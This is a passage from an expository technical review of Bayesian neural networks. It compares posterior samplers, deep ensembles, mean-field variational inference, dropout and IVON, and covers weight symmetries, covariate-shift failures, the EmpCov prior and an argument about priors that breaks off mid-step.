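All the samplers improved the log predictive density, and the gain was large on the transformer. Accuracy on the transformer hardly changed, and two of the three samplers were slightly less accurate than the ensemble. On the ResNet-18, SGLD with cyclical steps, a method from 2020, was marginally better than pSMILE, so the gain seems to come more from sampling around trained networks than from using the newest sampler.

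The sampling itself took little compute. Each ResNet-18 chain ran for 15,000 steps on batches of 512, or about 150 passes through the training images, whereas HMC needed 70,000 passes for one sample from a much smaller network. But the comparison favors the samplers, because they had this sampling time on top of the training that both they and the ensemble received. The ensemble could have used the same time to train extra members.

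Sommer and Rügamer's largest image example is a convolutional network with 73 million weights, from *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (2024), by Paulin and colleagues. Compared with stochastic weight averaging, which averages weights from late in a training run, sampling cut the network's loss on CIFAR-10 test images from 0.56 to 0.31 and its calibration error from 0.014 to 0.005. These figures don't show whether sampling would beat a deep ensemble at that size.

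Measured running times complicate the claim that Bayesian and ordinary deep ensembles need equal compute. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on two small tabular datasets. Per ensemble member, the Bayesian version took 12.22 times as long on a dataset of aircraft wing noise (1,503 rows) and 8.25 times as long on a dataset of radar signals (351 rows). Sommer and Rügamer are among the co-authors, so the figures don't come from opponents of the Bayesian approach.

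The same experiments show why someone might accept the extra computation. On the wing data, 10 chains took about as much computation as 125 ordinary networks. The chains had a log predictive density of 0.766, compared with 0.029 for the networks, and their typical error was half as large. On the radar data, a single chain had a log predictive density of −0.154, compared with −0.292 for an ensemble of 8,000 networks that used nearly 1,000 times as much computation. The gap in accuracy, 94.4% against 91.5%, amounts to only two cases in a test set of about 70, but the gap in log predictive density is harder to dismiss. It suggests that extra networks eventually stop helping because each is a single point estimate, whereas a chain also includes the uncertainty around each estimate.

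The different set-ups help explain the two claims about compute. In the experiments on tabular data, each chain took 60,000 steps over the full data, 50,000 of them to tune the sampler, while training the starting networks was quick. On a small ResNet with 76,106 weights, ten chains of SGHMC with small batches took 14.4 minutes, about 25% more than the 11.6 minutes for the plain ensemble. The benefit was also smaller than on the tabular data, with accuracy rising from 82.2% to 82.7% and log predictive density from −0.534 to −0.515. So sampling can take about as much compute as training, or less, when it uses small batches on a network that takes a while to train. However, the largest improvements come from small tabular datasets, where sampling is many times slower than training but both take little compute.

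Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that prediction remains demanding because, as with HMC, every stored sample has to process each new input. They estimate that prediction with recent Bayesian networks can be up to 1,000 times as computationally demanding as with one ordinary network, even when the work runs in parallel. The ResNet-18 experiment kept 100 samples from each of eight chains, or 800 networks, whose weights take up roughly 36 gigabytes, compared with 45 megabytes for an ordinary network. For a system that makes predictions continuously, these demands outweigh any saving in training. Sommer and Rügamer propose compressing the samples into a smaller set after sampling, but they present this as a research programme and not yet as a working tool.

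They also accept that nobody can guarantee convergence in a large network with a realistic amount of computation, and they defend sampling as a better approximation than its rivals. A high log predictive density doesn't establish convergence either, and Sommer, Diao and colleagues warn that the samples may still not represent the posterior faithfully. The case for warm-started sampling therefore rests on its predictions, and it is a good case for small and medium-sized networks.

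### Fitting a simple distribution instead

Variational inference turns the search for the posterior into an optimisation problem. One chooses a family of simple distributions $q(w)$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w)-\log p(w)]$, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It looks as though computing it would require the unknown evidence $p(D)$, but an identity gets round this:

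$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{objective}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)$$

The left side doesn't depend on $q$, so raising the objective must lower the last term, the distance to the posterior. The first part of the objective is higher when $q$ favors weights that fit the data, and the second keeps $q$ near the prior.

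The most common choice is mean-field variational inference, in which $q$ gives every weight its own Gaussian, independent of all the others:

$$q(w)=\prod_j \mathcal{N}(w_j;\,\mu_j,\,\sigma_j^2)$$

One approximation to the posterior gives each weight $w_j$ an independent Gaussian with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. A network with a million weights then needs two million numbers, while a Gaussian with all the correlations between weights would need about 500 billion. Blundell and colleagues' method trains the means and standard deviations by ordinary gradient descent. At each step it draws $w_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\xi_j$, where $\xi_j$ is random noise, and adjusts $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ to improve the objective.

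Treating weights as independent is a strong assumption because it ignores correlations that can greatly affect the variance of the output. For example, suppose a model with output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is trained only on inputs where $x_1=x_2$. The data fix the sum of the weights quite precisely but hardly constrain their difference. Suppose each weight has posterior variance 1 and their correlation is −0.99. For the input $(1,1)$, the output is $w_1+w_2$, with variance $1+1-1.98=0.02$. For $(1,-1)$, it is $w_1-w_2$, with variance $1+1+1.98=3.98$.

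For a Gaussian posterior with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best independent variances have an exact formula. The part of the divergence that depends on them is $\tfrac12\sum_j\big[\sigma_j^2(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}-\log\sigma_j^2\big]$, and setting its slope to zero gives

$$\sigma_j^2=\frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}}$$

This is the variance that weight $j$ would have if all the other weights were known. In the example it is $1-0.99^2=0.0199$ for each weight. The variances of independent weights add, so both outputs get a variance of about 0.04.

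| Output | True variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1+w_2$ | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| $w_1-w_2$ | 3.98 | 0.04 |

The method shrinks the variances so far because the divergence heavily penalises a $q$ that puts probability where the posterior has almost none. Independent weights with variance 1 would often produce settings like $w_1=w_2=1$, whose sum is 14 posterior standard deviations from its mean. The narrow distribution avoids such settings, but its variance is 100 times too small for the difference between the weights and twice too large for their sum.

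The first fault critics noticed in the mean-field approximation was that it is too certain about differences such as $w_1-w_2$. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) examined data that fall into two clusters with a gap between them. A network can fit both clusters and still take many shapes in the gap, but only if its weights change together, so that one unit's effect on the clusters cancels another's. The data leave these coordinated changes open, as they do $w_1-w_2$. Independent weights cannot vary in this coordinated way, and enough independent variation to produce high uncertainty in the gap would also spoil the fit at the clusters, so the objective removes it. A companion paper by Foong, Burt and colleagues, *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden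 layer of ReLU units. At suitable points between two inputs, the mean-field variance cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two inputs. A network that is confident at both clusters must therefore be fairly confident in the middle.

The overstated variance of $w_1+w_2$ received less attention until Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved that the problem is general in Bayesian linear regression. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field variance of the prediction is at least as large as the exact variance. This happens because the posterior is narrowest in the directions where the training data vary most. The mean-field approximation cannot align with such a direction unless that direction coincides with a single weight, so it mixes the narrow variance with wider ones. New inputs usually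 resemble the training inputs, so the error affects the predictions people are most likely to want.

They also showed that the two errors balance: the ratios of mean-field variance to exact variance along the posterior's principal directions always average one. In the example they are 1.99 and 0.01. With many weights, the ratios can therefore be very large in the few directions that the data determine. For instance, if the prior variance is 1, the data might reduce it to 0.01 in one direction that involves all the weights equally and leave it unchanged in the others. The mean-field variance in that direction is 0.02 with two weights but 0.91 with 1,024. In the larger model, mean-field therefore loses nearly all the certainty gained from the data, though its average prediction is still correct.

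The proof covers linear models only, but Odgers and colleagues offer a small neural network experiment as preliminary evidence that the effect carries over. A mean-field network with two layers of 16 units, fitted to a sine wave, had narrow error bars. With 512 units per layer, the error bars were much wider over the same data. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues had already proved a more extreme result in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022). With Gaussian noise and certain activation functions, including tanh, the best mean-field predictions return to those of the prior as the layers become infinitely wide, so the average prediction goes wrong too. The result doesn't extend to every activation function, and its bounds are too loose to say how wide a practical network would have to be.

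In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argued that a deep network doesn't need correlated weights, because its layers can create the correlations. The two-weight example supports this. We can replace $w_1$ and $w_2$ with products $a\,b_1$ and $a\,b_2$, where $a$ is a weight in a second layer. Suppose $a$ has mean 0 and variance 0.99, $b_1$ and $b_2$ have means 1 and −1 and variances of about 0.01, and all three are independent. The products then have variance 1 and correlation −0.99, as required, because the shared factor $a$ moves them in opposite directions.

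This shows that good independent distributions exist for deep networks, and Foong, Burt and colleagues proved a similar result. But training may not find them. In their experiments, variational inference on deeper networks still produced too little uncertainty between clusters of data. The training objective also measures how far a distribution is from the posterior over weights, so a distribution that gives good predictions may score badly.

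### Dropout and IVON

Monte Carlo dropout needs the least computation of the methods in this family. Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off a random share of the units at every training step, and developers normally turn it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, running the network many times with different units missing, and averaging the results. They showed that training with dropout and weight decay approximately maximises the variational objective for a particular $q$, in which the weights leaving a unit are either all at their learned values or all zero, and units are dropped independently.

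Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training and only one stored network, which explains much of its popularity. But the spread of its predictions depends heavily on the dropout rate. If a weight has a learned value of 1 and its unit stays on 90% of the time, its variance is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, whether the network was trained on a hundred examples or a million. A true posterior would narrow as data accumulate. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) removes this fault by learning the rate from the data. Weights from different units remain independent, so the method can still misjudge the uncertainty in their sums and differences.

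Supporters of variational methods now usually point to IVON, an optimiser that Shen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*. At each step, IVON draws one set of weights from a mean-field Gaussian and computes one gradient. It estimates how sharply the loss curves along each weight from the relation between the gradient and the weights' random displacement from the mean. It uses this estimate to scale the learning step and to set each weight's variance, which is small where the loss curves sharply. IVON therefore needs about as much computation as Adam, the standard optimiser. Shen and colleagues reported that it matched or beat Adam on large networks, including the language model GPT-2, and gave better uncertainty estimates.

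IVON did less well in a test by Sommer, Diao and colleagues, who have a rival method. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with IVON's default settings. It was more accurate than an ordinary network, 87.4% against 85.4%, but its log predictive density was worse, at −1.62 against −0.44. It typically gave the correct label a probability of about 20%, where the ordinary network gave 64%. A single pSMILE chain was better on both measures, at 88.6% and −0.35. The researchers tuned the step sizes of their own samplers over a wide range but not IVON's settings, so the gap may be due more to the defaults than to the method. Among variational methods, IVON has the strongest claim to work at the scale of modern networks, but different groups have reached different results on whether it improves uncertainty estimates.

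### How closely the cheaper methods match HMC

Izmailov and colleagues used their HMC samples to check several of these methods on two measures. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC give the same top label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's class probabilities and HMC's, averaged over images, and lower is better. As a reference point, they also compared one HMC chain with the other two.

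| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| SGHMC with cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |
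| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% (between chains) | 0.074 | 70.9% |

An ordinary network agreed with HMC on 85.5% of predictions, and HMC agreed with itself on 94.0%. Mean-field closed 38% of that gap, the deep ensemble 71% and the best small-batch sampler 84%. Mean-field was the poorest match among the approximate methods, even though it started from an already trained network and averaged 50 draws. It did poorly despite the network's 20 layers, although Farquhar and colleagues' argument might suggest that depth would help. The ensemble matched HMC better than mean-field did, even though mean-field is designed to approximate the posterior and the ensemble involves no explicit posterior.

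Agreement is a crude measure because two accurate classifiers agree on most images whatever their uncertainty, but the methods rank in nearly the same order by total variation. The HMC reference is also imperfect. If its three chains missed some region of the posterior, a method that found that region would score lower for finding it.

On the corrupted images (last column), HMC was the least accurate method in the table, almost eight points behind SGLD. This is a problem for anyone who sees closeness to the posterior as the goal. On clean images, methods that approximated the posterior better were mostly more accurate, but on corrupted images the methods that use less compute did better because they differed from HMC. Their robustness is therefore not evidence for the posterior they were meant to approximate.

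## How uncertainty about weights relates to uncertainty about outputs

Critics object that uncertainty about a network's weights is a poor guide to how much to trust its outputs. The weights can be very uncertain even when the output is nearly certain, and uncertainty about weights that made no difference in training can make predictions on new inputs worse.

Both problems show up in an approximate formula for the variance of the output, which is accurate when the output changes roughly linearly across the posterior:

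$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] \approx g(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,g(x)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance matrix of the weights, and $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output for input $x$ with respect to the weights. An uncertain weight adds no variance at an input where the output's gradient with respect to it is zero. Uncertainty in correlated weights can also cancel, as in the earlier example, where two weights each had variance 1 but their sum had variance 0.02.

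### Many weight settings for one function

Some uncertainty about weights has no bearing on the output at all, because hidden units can swap places and tanh units can flip their signs, as the discussion of HMC's convergence mentioned. If a tanh unit receives the total input $a$ and has outgoing weight $v$, then

$$(-v)\tanh(-a) = v\tanh(a)$$

so reversing the sign of every weight into and out of the unit, along with its bias, changes nothing downstream. Wiese and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, write out both derivations.

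With $H$ tanh units in a layer, at least $H! \times 2^H$ weight settings compute each function. For 50 units that is about $3\times10^{79}$. In a deeper network the counts for the layers multiply. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) worked out the structure of these equivalent settings in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, and for almost all weight settings there are no others. The exceptions are networks with redundant units, which Farrugia-Roberts (2023) analysed in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*.

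ReLU networks have a continuous version of the sign flip. Multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number doesn't change the function, so a whole curve of weight settings gives the same function. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) points out that this rescaling affects the posterior differently from swapping units. A Gaussian prior gives every reordered copy of a network the same density because swapping units doesn't change the sum of the squared weights, but rescaling does change that sum. For example, a unit with one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 0.5 has a sum of squares of 4.25, while the equivalent unit with both weights equal to 1 has a sum of 2. With a prior variance of 1, the balanced pair has about three times the posterior density.

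Laurent and colleagues proved that the balanced point is unique. In their experiments with a very small classifier, networks trained with weight decay always ended some way from that point, though weight decay might be expected to push them to it. Rescaling therefore adds to the spread of the weights in practice as well as in theory.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network with this kind of redundancy is $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$. Suppose both weights have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the training data fix the product $w_1w_2$ at 1, give or take 0.01. The settings (1, 1), (2, 0.5), (0.1, 10) and (−1, −1) all fit equally well. Only the prior limits how far the posterior extends along the curve $w_2 = 1/w_1$.

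On the positive half of the curve, the weights can be written as $w_1 = e^{u}$ and $w_2 = e^{-u}$. The posterior density of $u$ is then proportional to $\exp(-\cosh 2u)$, and the negative half is its mirror image. Integrating over both halves gives each weight a variance of 1.43.

| | Before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of $w_1$ | 1 | 1.20 |
| Standard deviation of $w_2$ | 1 | 1.20 |
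| Standard deviation of the output at $x = 1$ | 1 | 0.01 |

Training has made each weight more uncertain, but the output is a hundred times less uncertain. Part of each weight's spread comes from the negative copy, but the standard deviation is still 0.48 on the positive half alone.

Drawing the two weights independently, each from its own posterior distribution, leaves the uncertainty in each weight unchanged but raises the standard deviation of the output at $x=1$ from 0.01 to 1.43. The width of the weight posterior therefore does not measure predictive uncertainty on its own, and a large network has far more combinations of weights in which the same effect can occur.

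### Wider weights with narrower predictions

Trained networks show the same pattern. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied graph neural networks that predict a chemical property of a molecule from its atoms and the bonds between them. Only the output layer was Bayesian, with a mean-field posterior. The main dataset concerned the partition coefficient, which measures how a compound divides between two liquids such as oil and water.

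As the share of the training data used rose from 1% to 20%, the average standard deviation of the output weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, while the predictions became more accurate and more certain. These results are averages over 30 training runs. The same pattern appeared in five other molecular datasets.

The output layer is linear, so the general formula reduces to a sum:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y] \approx \sum_{i} z_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

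where $z_i$ is the $i$-th of 64 features that the network computes for the molecule, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the weight on that feature. An invented case with two features shows how the two uncertainties can part company. With features (1, 1) and standard deviations (0.05, 0.05), the output has a standard deviation of 0.071. With features (1.4, 0.1) and standard deviations (0.02, 0.20), the average weight uncertainty has more than doubled, to 0.11, but the output's standard deviation has halved, to 0.034. The network relies on the feature whose weight it has pinned down and hardly uses the other.

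Choi and colleagues found this shift in the real networks, where the large features increasingly coincided with the well-determined weights as the amount of data grew. When they added a penalty that discouraged this alignment, predictions became less certain and less accurate. When they rewarded alignment, predictive uncertainty fell, while the weights' standard deviations barely moved and accuracy stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that these experiments can't isolate alignment as the cause, because the penalties also changed the size and number of active features.

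In textbook theory, the exact posterior of a fixed model narrows as data accumulate, and with fixed features the exact posterior of a linear layer can only narrow. The result does not refute this theory, because here the features changed with the data and the posterior was a mean-field approximation. But these conditions are usual when people apply Bayesian methods to deep networks, and here the spread of the weights was a misleading measure of uncertainty.

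Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, found a case in which the effect of weight uncertainty grows even though the uncertainty itself hardly changes. They trained pairs of mean-field image classifiers from different random starts, then interpolated between the means and standard deviations of the two posteriors. In very wide networks, the standard deviations hardly changed along the way, but at the halfway point the variance of the noise entering each hidden layer, relative to the squared size of the layer's average output, was about four times as large as at the ends.

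When the mean weights of two trained networks were interpolated, the resulting network still classified well, but averaging over samples around those weights lost much of the accuracy. This is because each trained layer responds mainly to features from its own network. A layer made by averaging two trained layers therefore passes on a much weaker signal, while the random part of the weights stays just as large. In the widest networks, halving the standard deviations of the weights at the midpoint recovered most of the lost accuracy.

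### Networks that fit equally well and disagree

Different weight settings can still give different predictions. In the example of networks A, B and C, the average was useful because B fitted almost as well as A but gave a different answer. Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied when this happens in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, using a set-up that avoids sampling.

One study used a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and restricted its first-layer weights to 200,000 settings drawn at random from a Gaussian. With any one of these settings fixed, the rest of the network is a linear model whose posterior has an exact formula. The posterior predictive distribution is therefore exactly a weighted sum of 200,000 Gaussians, each weighted in proportion to the probability of the training labels under its first-layer setting.

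The sum of the candidates' contributions often had several separate peaks, so the network might predict a high value or a low one but was unlikely to predict one in between. With ten inputs and some sizes of network and training set, up to 98% of the candidates contributed noticeably. With 100 or 1,000 inputs and about as many training examples as hidden units, a single candidate often dominated, giving the prediction one peak.

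That last result depended on drawing candidates at random. Fisher and Marzouk next constructed 1,000 candidates that fit the training data equally well. They did this without swapping or rescaling any units, for instance by rotating the hidden features in a way that preserved the fit. These candidates made different predictions for new inputs, even where the random ones had made the same ones. The differences did not shrink when the number of inputs, hidden units and training examples all grew in proportion. In that regime, more data does not make the Bayesian prediction more confident, because the network's flexibility grows as fast as the evidence.

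An approximation that covers only one peak of the posterior misses the disagreement between predictions from different peaks and is overconfident. The experiments are small and use synthetic data and a discrete list of weight settings instead of a continuous prior. A continuous prior might fill in the gaps between the separate predictions, but Fisher and Marzouk note that a one-peak approximation would still be too narrow.

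A wide posterior over weights can reflect many weight settings that produce the same outputs, or settings that produce different outputs. The only way to tell which is to compute the outputs.

### Weights that the training data never test

The opposite failure occurs when a weight does not affect the training predictions but does affect later ones. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues identified this failure in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) while trying to explain why HMC did so badly on corrupted images. "Covariate shift" means that the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same.

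Their simplest example uses MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits in which many pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training image. Take the weight $w_k$ that connects such a pixel to a hidden unit. The network always multiplies it by zero, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior splits into two factors:

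$$p(w \mid D) \;\propto\; \underbrace{p(D \mid w_{-k})\,p(w_{-k})}_{\text{all the other weights}}\;\times\; \underbrace{p(w_k)}_{\text{prior}}$$

The posterior for the weight $w_k$ is the same as its prior, however much data there is, so the value of $w_k$ in each posterior sample is a random draw from that prior.

This does no harm while the pixel stays black. But suppose a test image has a grey border, so that 100 of these pixels have the value 0.5, and suppose each weight has a prior variance of 0.2, as in the HMC experiment on CIFAR-10. The extra input to a hidden unit is a sum of 100 independent terms, with variance

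$$100 \times 0.5^2 \times 0.2 = 5$$

or a standard deviation of about 2.2. That is enough to swamp a signal of ordinary size.

Ordinary training with weight decay avoids this problem. The data don't affect $w_k$, so weight decay shrinks it a little at every step until it is practically zero. The border then adds almost nothing, however bright it is. Without weight decay, these weights would stay at their random starting values.

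When the Bayesian method averages over many samples, the noise cancels in a linear model because positive and negative draws balance, so the average prediction equals that of the point estimate. In a neural network, the activation function prevents this cancellation. For example, a ReLU unit whose total input from the rest of the image is −1 should output zero. Adding noise with variance 5 switches the unit on in about a third of the samples and raises its average output to 0.48. The next layer therefore receives a signal unrelated to the digit, and averaging more samples won't remove it.

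Izmailov and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond constant black pixels, which are easy to spot and delete. Whenever the training inputs all satisfy some linear relation, the corresponding combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior distribution. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have equal values, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference keeps its prior variance of 0.4. Random noise that makes the pixels unequal then makes the network's output depend on that difference.

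The same is true of convolutional networks, which apply one small filter to every patch of an image, except that the relation must hold within the patches. The researchers expect a similar problem deeper in a network, where the outgoing weights of a unit that outputs zero on all the training data keep their prior distribution.

They checked the prediction on MNIST by projecting the sampled first-layer weights onto the directions in which the images vary most and least. Along directions with almost no variation, the HMC samples matched the prior almost exactly, while the point estimate was close to zero. Adding noise to the test images along the 50 directions of least variation hurt the Bayesian average far more than the point estimate. When the noise was along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

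### Results on corrupted images

The failure that prompted this work appeared in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, which tested HMC on *CIFAR-10-C*, a set of images damaged by noise, blur, pixelation and other corruptions at five strengths. HMC lost its lead on these images, with 70.9% accuracy against 71.0% for a single network and 77.0% for the ensemble of 50. On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC reached 44% against the single network's 69%.

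Izmailov and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller networks, which let them test more kinds of shift. For each network, they ran one HMC chain of 100 samples, dropped the first ten, and compared the results with a point estimate and an ensemble of ten. With a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, the ensemble beat the Bayesian average on all or nearly all kinds of corruption. On images with added brightness or fog, a Bayesian network with a heavier-tailed prior did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. The Bayesian networks held up best on digits that were sheared, scaled, rotated or shifted. This fits the explanation, since moving a digit tends to preserve the linear relations among pixels, while random noise breaks them.

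They also tested the networks on images from a different source. When the convolutional MNIST network was applied to photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian average trailed both the ensemble and the single network by almost 20 points. When a CIFAR-10 network was applied to STL-10, a similar collection of photographs, the Bayesian average beat the single network but lost clearly to the ensemble. So the disadvantage varies with the type of shift, and the Bayesian average doesn't always lose to a point estimate.

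The mechanism also explains why methods further from the exact posterior did better on corrupted images in the earlier comparison. A deep ensemble averages several point estimates, all of which set the untested weights close to zero. Monte Carlo dropout and other approximations that start from ordinary training get some of the same protection.

### A prior matched to the inputs

If the untested weights keep their prior, the obvious remedy is a prior that keeps them small. Izmailov and colleagues proposed one they call EmpCov, for the weights that feed each unit of the first layer:

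$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma_x + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the distribution well defined. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $s^2$, the prior variance of the weights is $\alpha s^2 + \epsilon$, which equals $\epsilon$ for an always-black pixel. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.0001 would cut the variance in the example above from 5 to 0.0025. The prior uses the training images but not their labels, so it doesn't count the evidence in the labels twice.

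The EmpCov prior made the Bayesian networks considerably more robust, especially to noise and to changes of image source, and brought them roughly level with deep ensembles in two of the settings. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average still did worse than a point estimate. EmpCov alone helped little with the convolutional network on MNIST, so the researchers designed a second prior that also limits the sum of the weights in each filter. They could design each prior only after they understood the failure it was meant to address.

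### Recognizing unfamiliar images

Another test of uncertainty uses images that, unlike corrupted ones, belong to none of the classes the network knows, so the best response is low confidence. In the HMC study, the network trained on CIFAR-10 also received images from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other objects, and from SVHN, the collection of house numbers. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

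| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN (specialised detector) | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis (specialised detector) | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC detected unfamiliar images better than the ensemble did, by a trivial margin on CIFAR-100 and a modest one on SVHN. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, did better still. On SVHN it wrongly ranked about one in a hundred pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images, while HMC wrongly ranked twelve. SVHN should have been the easy case, because house numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in the training images. Averaging over the posterior does bring some of the hoped-for caution on unfamiliar inputs, but it is not the best way to get it, at least when caution is measured by the probability of the top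 label.

Small regression problems give mixed results too. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, trained networks on data with a gap in the middle. The true curve passed smoothly through the gap, but HMC gave very wide error bars there because the prior allowed much wigglier functions than were needed to fit the data. An approximate method with the same average prediction and far narrower error bars got a better log predictive density, −0.25 against −0.42. Yao and colleagues conclude that a good score doesn't show that a method has found the true posterior. The result also means that the true posterior can give error bars that are too wide.

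Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found the reverse when they trained networks on the middle of a curve and tested them on its ends. HMC was very overconfident there, and its intervals contained almost none of the true values. Mean-field inference with ReLU units gave better uncertainty estimates with much less computation. They suspect this is partly because the HMC chains explored the posterior poorly, so the result may be due more to the sampler than to the posterior.

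### How far the defenders' reply succeeds

Defenders of Bayesian networks reply that only the posterior predictive distribution matters, and that redundancy in the weights does it no harm. For an exact average the part about redundancy is correct. Suppose the posterior consists of $K$ equivalent copies, each with probability $1/K$, and let $\bar p$ be the average prediction within one copy. Since $\bar p$ is the same for all of them,

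$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\,\bar p = \bar p$$

and it makes no difference whether $K$ is 1 or $10^{79}$. Rochussen (2024), in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, notes that the usual priors do give the copies identical shapes, because they treat all the weights alike. Rescaled ReLU networks have unequal probabilities, but they too compute the same function, so averaging over them is equally harmless. The first of the critics' complaints, that weights may be uncertain when outputs are not, is therefore an argument against reading anything into the width of the weight posterior. It is no argument against the average itself.

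The copies cause more trouble for approximate methods. A single Gaussian fitted to cover two copies has its centre between them. In the two-weight network, the midpoint of the copies at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is (0, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, showed that variational methods can settle between copies, which worsens both the predictions and the fit to the posterior. Their analysis of the spacing between copies suggests that the problem gets worse in wider networks. They propose a variational distribution that stays the same when the units are reordered, while Rochussen fixes some of the weights so that only one copy remains. For samplers, the redundancy mostly wastes time. Papamarkou and colleagues note that a chain can get stuck at one copy or use computation visiting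 others that add nothing new.

Some weights connect to border pixels that are zero in every training image. Two networks that differ only in these weights agree on all the training images but disagree on images where those pixels are nonzero. The difference in weights is therefore not redundant, and it damages the predictive distribution, the one that defenders of Bayesian training say we should judge. Running HMC for longer wouldn't help, since the exact posterior for those weights is the prior.

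Defenders of Bayesian training can still blame the prior instead of Bayes' rule, and the gains from the EmpCov prior support this view. An independent Gaussian prior on every weight assumes that the corner of an image matters as much as the centre, which is implausible for handwritten digits.

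## What a prior over weights says about functions

Researchers rarely have as clear a hint about what prior a weight should have as they do for weights attached to the corners of a digit image, so they usually give all the weights the same independent Gaussian prior. This prior implies a distribution over input-output functions. Predictions depend on that distribution, but nobody chooses it directly.

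Sampling from it is simple. One draws a full set of weights from the prior $p(w)$, puts them into the network, and gets one function $f_w$. The prior probability of any set $A$ of functions is

$$P(f \in A) = \int p(w)\,\mathbb{1}[f_w \in A]\,dw$$

which depends on the architecture as much as on $p(w)$. Take the two-weight network $f(x) = w_1w_2x$ again, with a standard Gaussian prior on each weight. The slope $w_1w_2$ also has mean 0 and variance 1, but it isn't Gaussian. It lies within 0.1 of zero with probability 22%, against 8% for a Gaussian of the same variance, and it exceeds 3 in size with probability 2%, against 0.3%. The prior therefore favours nearly flat lines along with the occasional very steep one. A third weight in the chain would exaggerate both tendencies.

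### The argument from corrupted labels

Gelada and Buckman argued in the blog post *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks* that such an accidental prior could make Bayesian uncertainty estimates worthless. For simplicity, they assume that labels contain no noise, so a function has likelihood 1 if it gets every training label right and 0 otherwise. Let $f^*$ be the true function and $D$ the training set. Their argument has four steps.

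1. Add to $D$ some further images with deliberately wrong labels. Large networks can fit even this corrupted set perfectly, as Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017. So some setting of the weights gives a function $f_{\text{bad}}$ that is right on all of $D$ and wrong on the extra images.
2. Both $f^*$ and $f_{\text{bad}}$ have likelihood 1 on $D$.
3. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of their posterior probabilities is then the ratio of their prior probabilities:

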